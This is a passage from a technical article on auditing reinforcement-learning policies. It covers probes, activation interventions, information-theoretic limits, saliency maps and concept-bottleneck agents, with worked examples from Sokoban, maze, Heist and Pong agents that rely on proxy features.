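|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses both concepts. Random edits worked about 30% of the time in five of the six cases, so without the random probes for comparison, a useless edit could have looked like a partial success. The success rates of random edits also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore the least convincing.

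The edits worked less well when they were too weak to change the plan, or so strong that they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" edits also reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so the agent seems to plan its own path largely by ruling squares out.

Another experiment comes closer to diagnosing a fault. In 200 further levels, the agent starts near a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent failed all of these levels unless it had extra time to compute before its first move. When Bush and colleagues edited its plan to include a step into the corridor, it solved levels that it had failed before. This edit worked well in the second layer, but editing the planned push of the box there worked no better than a random edit, even though the 1x1 probes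 decode box pushes best in that layer. Decoding a feature well from a layer therefore does not guarantee that editing it there will correct the fault.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan in another network of the same design by inspecting its channels, without using probes. Each channel is a grid of activations with one value per square. In 59 of the channels, high values mark the squares where the agent or a box will move in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of solved levels dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the 59.

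They then tried to redirect the agent's next action in 10,000 situations. Editing the channels for box movement succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing with a probe in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included situations where it was. An intervention may therefore fail because researchers tested a feature in situations where it plays no role.

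Interventions are also harder to design than probes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and research question of Bush and colleagues, but not their results. The team rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 main findings on average, and did better on the probing results than on the interventions.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

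Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in conditions that differ from training. In a well-known example, a network learned to find cheese in mazes where, during training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and runs towards that corner, so the corner serves as a proxy feature.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, visually inspected a layer about halfway through this network and found that 11 of its 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The action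 changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly through the position of the cheese, but other information in them matters too.

A comparison with random channels gave a less clear result. Copying the 11 cheese channels from a random maze changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across all squares in 30 mazes, compared with 0.54% for 11 random channels. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, copying the cheese channels still changed the probabilities by 0.88%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the position of the cheese.

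They could nevertheless redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent then often went to the part of the maze that corresponds to this activation. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, so the edit did not remove the agent's bias.

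The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the agent was much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An experimenter who only adds or only subtracts a vector could wrongly conclude that a feature is unused.

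### A fixed preference in Heist

In normal levels of the game Heist, a player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks and reach a gem. A small network with five convolutional layers learned to play the game well. In a cross-shaped test maze without locks, each key and the gem lay in a separate arm. The agent could go straight to any of them, but it still took the blue key first in about 93% of trials. The locks justified this preference in training, but it is a bias in a maze without them.

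In the later convolutional layers, the same channels respond to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels of activation, so this preference does not depend on a separate channel for each object. When the agent took the same walk towards different objects, the average activations of these channels rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another.

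The activation level also reflects how far the game has progressed. In one channel, strongly negative values cover the areas the agent still has to visit, and they return to nearly zero as it collects the objects there. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. A linear probe could identify the agent's next target with up to 99% accuracy, but one cannot tell from this score that the choice of target depends on the overall activation level.

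Adding the same number to every activation in a layer tests this dependence. With an offset of +4.8 in a late layer, the agent took the green key first in 94% of trials, probably because the higher activations resemble those after it has collected the blue key. With an offset of −5.8, it took the red key first in 52% of trials, which this explanation does not predict. Getting the agent to take the gem first was harder. The best rate was 50% with an offset in the first layer, compared with 3% in the late layer. The edit can replace one preference with another, but it doesn't give full control over the order.

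A more targeted edit sets the activations to zero in some areas of the maze. When this edit covered three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited areas no matter which objects they contained, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training.

### Unnatural activations and backup copies

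An edit may create a latent state that no real situation would produce, and the resulting action might then reveal little about how the policy normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying individual activations will often create such states. In their simplest case, the normal activations for a class fill a circle of radius r around a central point. Relative to that point, (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the circle. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the circle. They also found that three common methods produced unnatural activations in practice.

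Grant and colleagues point out that such a shift is harmless if it does not affect what the later layers compute. It is misleading if it activates a normally dormant pathway, because the action may then change as predicted but for the wrong reason. Testing random edits of equal length does not rule this out, because the chosen direction may be the only one that activates the pathway.

Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping their edits within the normal range of activations. In Heist, setting activations to zero stays within that range, while most successful edits of single channels needed values above 99.9% of normal ones, so the zero edits are better evidence. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations when learning which directions to copy in a seven-billion-parameter language model. The penalty made the copied activations more natural, and the edits predicted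 behaviour as accurately as before.

Conversely, editing a feature that the policy uses may leave its actions unchanged if the network has another copy of that feature. Suppose that a head responds to the larger of two copies, and both equal 1. Setting either copy alone to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 does. In the maze network, placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 cheese channels, so Mini and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

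One solution is to edit several places in the network at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tests this in three language models by looking for interactions between two places. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when both places were edited together than when each was edited alone. A single edit that changes nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the policy does not use the feature.

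Missing features pose a further difficulty because, if no probe can find the closed door in the robot's latent state, researchers do not know which direction to add or erase. Testing the robot at real doors does not show where in the network the information was lost.

### Networks with readable weights

Researchers can also work with a network's weights instead of its activations. In one experiment, researchers edited the weights of an agent in the game CoinRun to blind it to certain objects. Researchers can analyse weights without editing them, which avoids the problem of unnatural activations. This is difficult in most networks because each layer applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

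Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced these functions with products of two linear ones. Each output y of such a bilinear layer has the form

y = (u·x)(v·x)

where x is the input and u and v are weights. This can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares:

y = λ₁(f₁·x)² + λ₂(f₂·x)² + …

Each f is a pattern in the input, and its λ determines how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁² − x₂², so we can tell from the weights alone that the output rises with the magnitude of x₁ and falls with the magnitude of x₂.

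Bilinear networks performed about as well as ordinary ones in four games, including the maze game and Heist. In the maze network, Oozeer and colleagues trained probes to detect cheese at one particular position. The probes' F1 score was already 99.9% after the first layer, so the probes alone revealed little about what the later layers do. The researchers then traced a probe's weights back to the preceding bilinear layer and found two patterns that together detect cheese. In a separate test on the final layers, the agent still solved nearly all mazes after the researchers removed all but the strongest pattern for each action.

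This method requires a network with bilinear layers, so it can't be applied directly to most existing policies. The patterns can also be hard to interpret. Oozeer and colleagues needed 16 components to explain 90% of the variance in the weights of a single cheese probe, and found that the inputs that activate a pattern most strongly often didn't show what it meant.

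## The view that a good policy should discard information

When a probe fails to find a variable, the policy may be better off without it. For example, the pattern of the carpet does not affect where the parcel robot should drive. If the encoder drops the pattern, the head does not have to learn to ignore it, and the robot drives as before when the building gets a new carpet. Researchers who approach policies through information theory therefore begin by working out which facts good action depends on, and they regard the absence of any other fact as harmless or even useful.

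On this view, a low probe score means little until the auditor has established what information the task requires. Layers can only preserve or lose information about the environment, so training a policy partly means choosing what to lose. The auditor should therefore also check for information that the latent state contains but should not.

### Beliefs and sufficient statistics

Theory gives an exact account of what an agent with a limited view can afford to forget. It starts from the belief, which gives each state s a probability b(s) based on the history so far. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

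b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, O is the probability of observing o′ in s′, and the sum runs over all states s. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A statistic is anything computed from the history of observations and actions. It is sufficient if an agent can keep the statistic, discard the history and still act as well as before. The belief is sufficient because, as Lambrechts and colleagues explain, the best return an agent can expect depends on the history only through the belief.

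Suppose the parcel robot has a long-range sensor for doors. The sensor reports "closed" 90% of the time at closed doors and 10% of the time at open ones, and 20% of doors are closed. One report of "closed" raises the odds that the door is closed from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. A second raises them to 81:4, or 95%. A "closed" report and an "open" report cancel out in either order, so the robot can discard the order of the reports.

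Whether the robot can forget more depends on what it still has to decide. Suppose that driving up to a closed door wastes 6 minutes and turning around at an open one wastes 4. The robot should then turn around if the probability p that the door is closed satisfies 6p > 4(1 − p), or p > 40%. It should turn around at both 69% and 95%, so if it has to decide now, it can treat the two beliefs alike. If another report is coming, it has to remember which belief it holds, even though its next action doesn't require this, because an "open" report would lower 69% to 20%, where it should drive on, but would lower 95% only to 69%, where it should still turn around.

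Some loss remains however good the latent state is. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the smallest expected loss for two possible states with different best actions:

loss = min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two states, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses from choosing the wrong action in each. Before the first report, the robot loses at least min(0.2 × 6, 0.8 × 4) = 1.2 minutes on average. No encoder can prevent this, because the information has not reached the robot. If the same action is best in both states, confusing them causes no loss.

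*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) applies the idea of a sufficient statistic to the memory of a vision-language-action model. It also discusses bisimulation, which compares situations by the rewards and next states they lead to, not by how they look.

### Recurrent networks in a T-shaped maze

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks learn something like the belief without being explicitly trained to. Their agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down, and only the first observation indicates which. The reward is 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall, with a discount factor of 0.98. The networks estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

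With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 51 positions and two layouts, or 102 states. An optimal agent visits them all equally often, and its history always identifies the current one. Its latent state can therefore share at most log₂(102) = 6.67 bits with the belief. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits, so their estimates can't be much too low. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the best return, and the correlation between information and return across networks and stages of training was 0.82.

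In the maze, an actor that can recognise the crossroads needs to remember only one bit, the layout. The 5-bit threshold comes from networks that had to estimate rewards, which shrink with distance, so the treasure is worth 3.3 from ten steps away but only 1.5 from fifty. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating rewards generally takes more information than acting well. The threshold does not necessarily apply to actors, or to other tasks.

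They then added variables that drift at random and have nothing to do with the treasure, and gave the agent noisy observations of these as well. As the agent trained on reward alone, its latent state came to hold more information about the position and layout and less about the drifting variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had begun to play optimally.

The network still kept some irrelevant information. With four drifting variables, the latent state held more information about them than about the maze, simply because they contained much more information. An auditor who examined only the finished network could easily have concluded that it relied mostly on noise. Comparing several stages of training would have corrected that impression.

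### What the actor needs and what the critic needs

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) defines a representation as optimal if some head can perform as well with it as any network could, and if it has as few distinct latent states as possible.

The paper's example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The levels differ in the specifications, number and order of the parts. The agent earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The optimal encoder for the actor has two latent states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. It discards the part's shape, the number of parts left and everything about the next part. An auditor who probed for these variables would probably list them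 all as missing, but adding them could not improve the agent's decisions.

The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts are left, so its optimal encoder has a separate latent state for every possible value. This encoding is no use to the actor because it does not indicate whether the current part is defective. An actor that had to rely on it would do best to reject every part.

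Garcin and colleagues checked whether trained networks specialise in this way. They used PPO to train agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The actor and critic either shared one encoder or had separate ones. The table shows how four information measures changed when the encoders were separate.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
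| I(Z; L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | Predicting future reward | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Identifying the action taken between two consecutive latent states | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive latent states from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results match the assembly line example, where the optimal actor's latent state contains no information about the next one. In Procgen, this kind of information almost disappeared from the actor's encoder. The 37% increase in the actor's information about future reward is more surprising, since an actor doesn't need it. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the data. The critic affects which actions training reinforces, and so which situations the agent gets into. With separate encoders, the observations themselves contained more information about future reward, and the share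 that the actor's encoder extracted did not change significantly. Information measures therefore depend on the choice of episodes, as probe scores do.

The first row of the table is the most useful for finding biases. Knowing which training level it is in allows an agent to memorise answers. On the assembly line, it could learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on how much such an agent can lose on new levels:

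return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √(2D² I(Z; L) / |L|)

Here Z is the actor's latent state, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is chosen so that every return lies between −D/2 and D/2. For D = 20, 200 levels and I(Z; L) = 0.5 nats, the limit is √(2 × 400 × 0.5 / 200) = √2, or about 1.41. This is a fairly strong guarantee, since returns can range from −10 to 10. If the latent state identified the level perfectly, I(Z; L) would be ln 200 = 5.3 nats and the limit would rise to 4.6. With 2,000 levels and 0.5 nats, the limit would be 0.45.

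With this measure, the auditor doesn't have to guess which detail identifies the level. The colour of a wall and the number of parts would both raise I(Z; L). If the value is suspiciously high, ordinary probes can help find the detail responsible.

A high value does not prove bias, because the formula gives only an upper bound on the loss. The head may ignore the information, or the information may be unavoidable. Suppose two levels are equally common, with 10% of parts defective in the first and 30% in the second. A part that the agent should reject is then more likely to come from the second level, so even the optimal actor's latent state contains about 0.05 bits of information about the level.

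### Dividing the loss between encoder and head

Unlike these measures, the method of Hüyük and colleagues shows how much reward an agent loses because of a fault. It splits the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible return, into recognition regret from the encoder and decision regret from the head.

Their smallest example has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and only state 2 gives a reward, of 1 per visit. Action 1 leads from state 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. In state 2, action 0 leads back to 1. Every other choice leads to state 0. The best agent therefore goes to state 2 and then alternates between 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the three states are

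v₀ = 0.9v₁, v₁ = 0.9v₂, v₂ = 1 + 0.9v₁

An agent that starts in state 0 can expect v₀ = 4.263.

Now suppose the encoder has to read the state from a noisy image, and in 10% of cases it outputs one of the three states at random. In states 0 and 1 the head goes wrong only if the output is 2, which has a probability of 0.1/3 = 0.033. In state 2 it goes wrong if the output is 0 or 1, with a probability of 0.067. The equations become

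v₀ = 0.9(0.033v₀ + 0.967v₁)

v₁ = 0.9(0.033v₀ + 0.967v₂)

v₂ = 1 + 0.9(0.067v₀ + 0.933v₁)

The solution is v₀ = 3.992. No head can do better with this encoder, so the recognition regret is 4.263 − 3.992 = 0.271.

In the final step, the head chooses at random 10% of the time. Half of these choices are wrong, which raises the probability of error by 0.05, to 0.083 for states 0 and 1 and 0.117 for state 2. (These sums are slightly too high, because some random choices replace ones that were already wrong.) The probabilities of the right action fall to 0.917 and 0.883, and v₀ falls to 3.680. The decision regret is 3.992 − 3.680 = 0.312, a little over half of the total. A probe on this encoder would identify the state correctly 93% of the time, but that accuracy doesn't show how much the encoder's errors lower v₀ or that the head's errors lower it more.

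Nobody can calculate the best return for a given encoder in a real network, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate it by retraining the head. They do this in a test environment, because the original head is already the product of training in the training environment, and retraining it there would usually show no decision regret. They also checked the method on faults they had built in. Most of the loss was decision regret when they forced agents to take random actions, and recognition regret when they masked random pixels.

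Hüyük and colleagues call a latent state under-specific if it contains too little information, often only a proxy feature, as in the maze agent described earlier that could see only colour. They call it over-specific if it contains everything the task requires plus nuisance features, as in the agent that could see everything.

Hüyük and colleagues repeated the experiment in a version of Pong that always plays out the same way. They added a bar at the top of the screen that counts frames, and distracting pictures that change from game to game. An agent can win this version using only the counter, by memorising when to move. All the agents did almost perfectly in training. The researchers then tested them with new starting positions, which make the counter useless, and with new distractions. In the table, 1 is the worst possible loss.

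| What the agent could see | New positions: encoder | New positions: head | New distractions: encoder | New distractions: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.003 | 0.652 | 0.002 | 0.696 |
| Game and distractions | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| Only the counter | 0.737 | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Only the game | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The agent that received all the information failed both tests, even though its encoder had kept what was needed to pass them. Hiding the counter fixed one failure, and the other went away when the distractions were also hidden. This supports the view that a policy can be better when it has less information.

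The agent that saw only the counter illustrates how probes can mislead. If it plays every training game the same way, the ball is always in the same place at frame 300, so a probe could locate it from the agent's latent state even though the agent has never seen the ball.

Limiting how much information a network keeps does not ensure that it keeps the right information. In the mazes, Hüyük and colleagues reduced the latent state of the agent that saw everything, starting from 64 channels. The head's share of the loss fell as intended. But nothing in the training mazes favoured the door's location over its colour, and the encoder increasingly relied on the colour of the key and door. The encoder's share of the loss therefore rose, and the total did not improve.

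### Probing for features that should not matter

Researchers can also probe directly for a nuisance feature, in which case a high score is bad. For policies that learn from demonstrations, the expert's previous action is a good feature to test. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. An imitator that copies the driver's previous action would match this demonstration at every step but one, but it would never set off when driving on its own.

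Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for this fault in policies for six simulated robots. The policies received the joint positions in the last two frames, from which they could infer the previous action. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the previous action from the policy's latent state and the expert's next action. Some of this information is legitimate because consecutive actions are similar, so they also made the prediction from the next action alone. The mean squared error was 0.0050 without the latent state and 0.00038 with it, so the latent state contained far more information about the previous action than the next action could account for.

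To remove the excess information, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the latent state and the next action, while the encoder learned to prevent this. The probe's error rose to 0.0060, so the latent state no longer helped predict the previous action. The policy's return on Hopper rose from 293 to 683, and to 1,086 when they also penalised the total information passing from encoder to head. The expert scored 1,780.

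Removing all information about the previous action worked less well. When the penalty also covered information that the previous action shares with the next one, the Hopper policy scored only 322. It needed some of that information to move smoothly.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because the policy acted better once the feature was gone. They also show that the usual test for imitators, predicting the expert's next action on held-out demonstrations, can be misleading. The original policy's error on this test was about a tenth that of the policy that scored 683. But the method requires someone to name the nuisance feature in advance, and Wen and colleagues did not get a significant improvement with images.

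*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes cars that repeat their last action when a pedestrian appears, and so brake late or not at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the latent state of a driving planner depends on each input. They combined 9,000 camera images with three route instructions and two records of past motion. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in features extracted from the latent state, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The instruction and past motion explained the remaining two thirds.

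A planner has good reason to use both of these, so the result does not prove a bias, but it suggests checking whether the car reacts enough to what it sees. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests such reactions using the planner's output, for example by measuring how far an irrelevant change in lighting moves the planned route.

Deciding what to discard is harder in medicine, because attributes that should not influence a decision are often linked to ones that should. Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, probed models that make predictions from patients' records but do not choose treatments. Even when the models had learned a different task, probes could predict a patient's sex from the models' latent states with a score of up to 0.85, age group with up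 to 0.87 and race with up to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Erasing such attributes could do harm, because a network that discards a patient's age may also lose information about how ill the patient is. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2020) found that latent states matched two common scores of illness severity better when the network also received demographic data.

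Checking whether an erasure has worked is also difficult. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several methods on models that read chest X-rays. After one of them, linear probes for demographic information did little better than chance, but nonlinear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.91. In another case, the model performed almost equally well across groups even though its latent state strongly encoded group membership, which suggests that decodability is a poor measure of unfairness.

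The clearest evidence about policies that choose treatments comes from their decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) used data on 207 patients in a programme to reduce opioid misuse. A policy with access to their personal attributes gave more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, male or non-Hispanic. A random policy was perfectly fair but less effective, because it discarded all information about the patients, including their pain scores.

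### When a discarded feature becomes necessary

The strongest challenge to this view is that a feature can be irrelevant in training and essential later. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) demonstrate this in *Bad Habits* with another T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour. Unlike in the maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, the corridor is wide enough for two separate routes. An agent that has learned the shortest routes goes up at once after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

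Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then added a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The agents' returns dropped because they could no longer choose the right goal. The ice did not change the task, and the agents could have taken the same detours in the original maze but had stopped doing so.

A latent state can therefore be sufficient in every state that the current policy visits without being sufficient in every state it could reach. Suau and colleagues prove that sufficiency in the visited states never requires more variables than sufficiency in all reachable states, and sometimes requires fewer. As a policy improves, it usually visits a narrower range of states, so good training can itself create the conditions for forgetting. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the policy produces the correlation it comes to rely on. Agents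 can also come to rely on a correlation that designers built into the training levels, as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.

Ordinary probing would miss the problem in the maze. On the agent's usual routes, a probe could read the signal's colour from the agent's location with perfect accuracy, and the mutual information between signal and latent state would be one bit. To check whether the agent still remembers the signal, an auditor has to move the agent to the other route, then fit and test the probe on the latent states recorded there.

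Lambrechts and colleagues ran a check of this kind by making their agents act partly or entirely at random. Information about the belief still increased over training, although there was less of it when the actions were more random. They attribute this to their networks having to estimate rewards and to exploration during training, which kept unusual situations in the data. *Breaking Habits* (2025) examines another possible influence, the use of the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) in training.

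The measures used to support discarding information share this weakness. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit that applies only to new levels from the same source as the training levels. Recognition regret depends on the test environment researchers choose. For example, the parcel robot's encoder would have no recognition regret in a building where every door is open.

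## The view that behaviour tests and readable policies are better tools

Engineers who suspect that the parcel robot relies on the lamp above the door can test this without examining its network. They switch the lamp off, leave the door open and see whether the robot still drives through. When building a new robot, they can also restrict its head to a short list of named quantities, such as whether the door is closed, and leave the lamp off the list. Researchers who prefer these methods argue that explanations of a black box are too easy to believe. Their best-known example comes from the Atari game Pong, where agents that seemed to follow the ball turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle.

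### Saliency maps

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down on the right side of the screen, and the game controls an enemy paddle on the left. A player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle, and the first to reach 21 points wins.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the agent's scores for its possible actions changed:

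S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original image, I′ is the image with one patch blurred, and π gives the scores before softmax. Suppose the scores for up and down are (2, 1), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 2). Then S = ½(1 + 1) = 1. If blurring changes them to (3, 0) instead, S is also 1, although the first change reverses the agent's choice and the second reinforces it. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but not which property of the patch it uses or how.

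Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. While the ball was approaching, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and after a winning shot it highlighted the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that reliably beats it. That reading is sensible, but the map did not highlight the opponent's paddle.

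Saliency maps can expose a shortcut that occupies its own region of the image. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player while a few extra pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. From the videos alone, 11 students judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, and with saliency maps added, 18 did.

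Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They tested such claims by changing the state of the game rather than blurring the image, because the game would never display a blurred one. In Breakout, a saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When they mirrored the wall, the map no longer highlighted the gap in the same way.

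In the maze game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing this number in different ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same course each time. The agent did depend on the number, but the number's saliency was almost no help in predicting the effect of changing it. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test.

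Later maps of Pong agents looked more reassuring than the first ones. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player.

### An agent built from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues also built agents whose decisions people can read directly. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every value has a meaning that people have fixed in advance, and the rest of the policy receives only these values. Their agents have two such layers in a row, and compute the action a from the last few frames s in three stages:

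a = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

1. The object extractor ω lists the objects in each frame, with properties such as their class, position, previous position, size and colour. In Pong, the main objects are the ball and the two paddles.
2. The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set of functions to these objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one. It has no weights to train.
3. The action selector ρ chooses an action based on the relations. It starts as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which the researchers train on reward. They then fit a decision tree to the network's choices and use the tree in its place.

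The first two stages form the encoder and the third is the head, so the latent state is a list of named numbers. The decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers. In the game Skiing, for example, the agent once steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

The relations are important for keeping the tree simple. Without them, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute distances from positions.

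This design also makes the policy easy to edit. A user can delete an object, a property, a relation or an action, and then train the action selector without it. Agents with these bottlenecks scored about as well as conventional ones or better in all nine games.

### The enemy's paddle

In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the conventional agents averaged 16.4 points and the concept-bottleneck agents averaged 17.2. But the decision tree chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

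Delfosse and colleagues then looked at how the enemy moves. The game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. They recorded the positions in every tenth frame while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. The paddle's height is a proxy feature that works as long as the enemy moves as it did in training.

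To check this, they made the enemy invisible but left it playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. The conventional agents evidently had a similar fault, but their saliency maps had looked sensible and nobody could read their policies.

A screen with only one paddle is also unfamiliar, which could make a network fail for other reasons. Another version of the game, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem. The enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is going. The agents' scores also dropped in this version.

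To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the enemy from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible enemy. This shows that the game is not too hard to play without seeing the enemy. An agent can win by returning the ball at steep angles, where the enemy struggles to reach it.

### Why a probe would still find the ball

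Suppose that an agent's latent state z contains only the height of the enemy's paddle. An auditor wants to know whether it represents the height of the ball, and records five frames of ordinary play. The paddle is at heights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the ball is at 1.1, 1.9, 3, 4.1 and 4.9. Least squares gives the probe

predicted ball height = 0.98z + 0.06

The sum of squared errors is 0.036 and the total variation is 9.64, so R² = 1 − 0.036/9.64 = 0.996. The auditor would conclude that the agent tracks the ball, but the latent state contains no information about the ball except what the paddle's height implies.

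The usual baselines do not catch this mistake. Shuffling the labels also removes their correlation with the paddle, so the probe scores near zero on them, and control labels only catch memorisation. The correlation comes from the game, so a larger sample of ordinary play would contain it too. The Pong agent that saw only a frame counter is an extreme case of the same problem.

An intervention can be misleading too. If the auditor adds the probe's direction to the latent state to simulate a higher ball, the edit instead raises the represented height of the enemy's paddle. The agent moves up as predicted, which seems to confirm that it follows the ball.

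As with the lamp and the door, the auditor needs data in which the heights of the ball and the paddle vary independently. Suppose each is at height 2 or 4 and all four combinations are equally common. The probe still predicts a ball height of about 2 when the paddle is at 2, and about 4 when it is at 4, so it is wrong by almost 2 in half the frames. Its R² falls to −0.96. A new probe fitted to these frames can do no better than an R² of 0.

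Fitting a new probe is essential because the old one may fail even if the network represents the ball. If a latent state contains both heights, a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to use some of each, because the two are nearly interchangeable in ordinary play. The second row of the table assumes that the probe averages them.

| Latent state contains | Old probe, ordinary frames | Old probe, separated frames | New probe, separated frames |
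|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle only | 0.996 | −0.96 | 0 |
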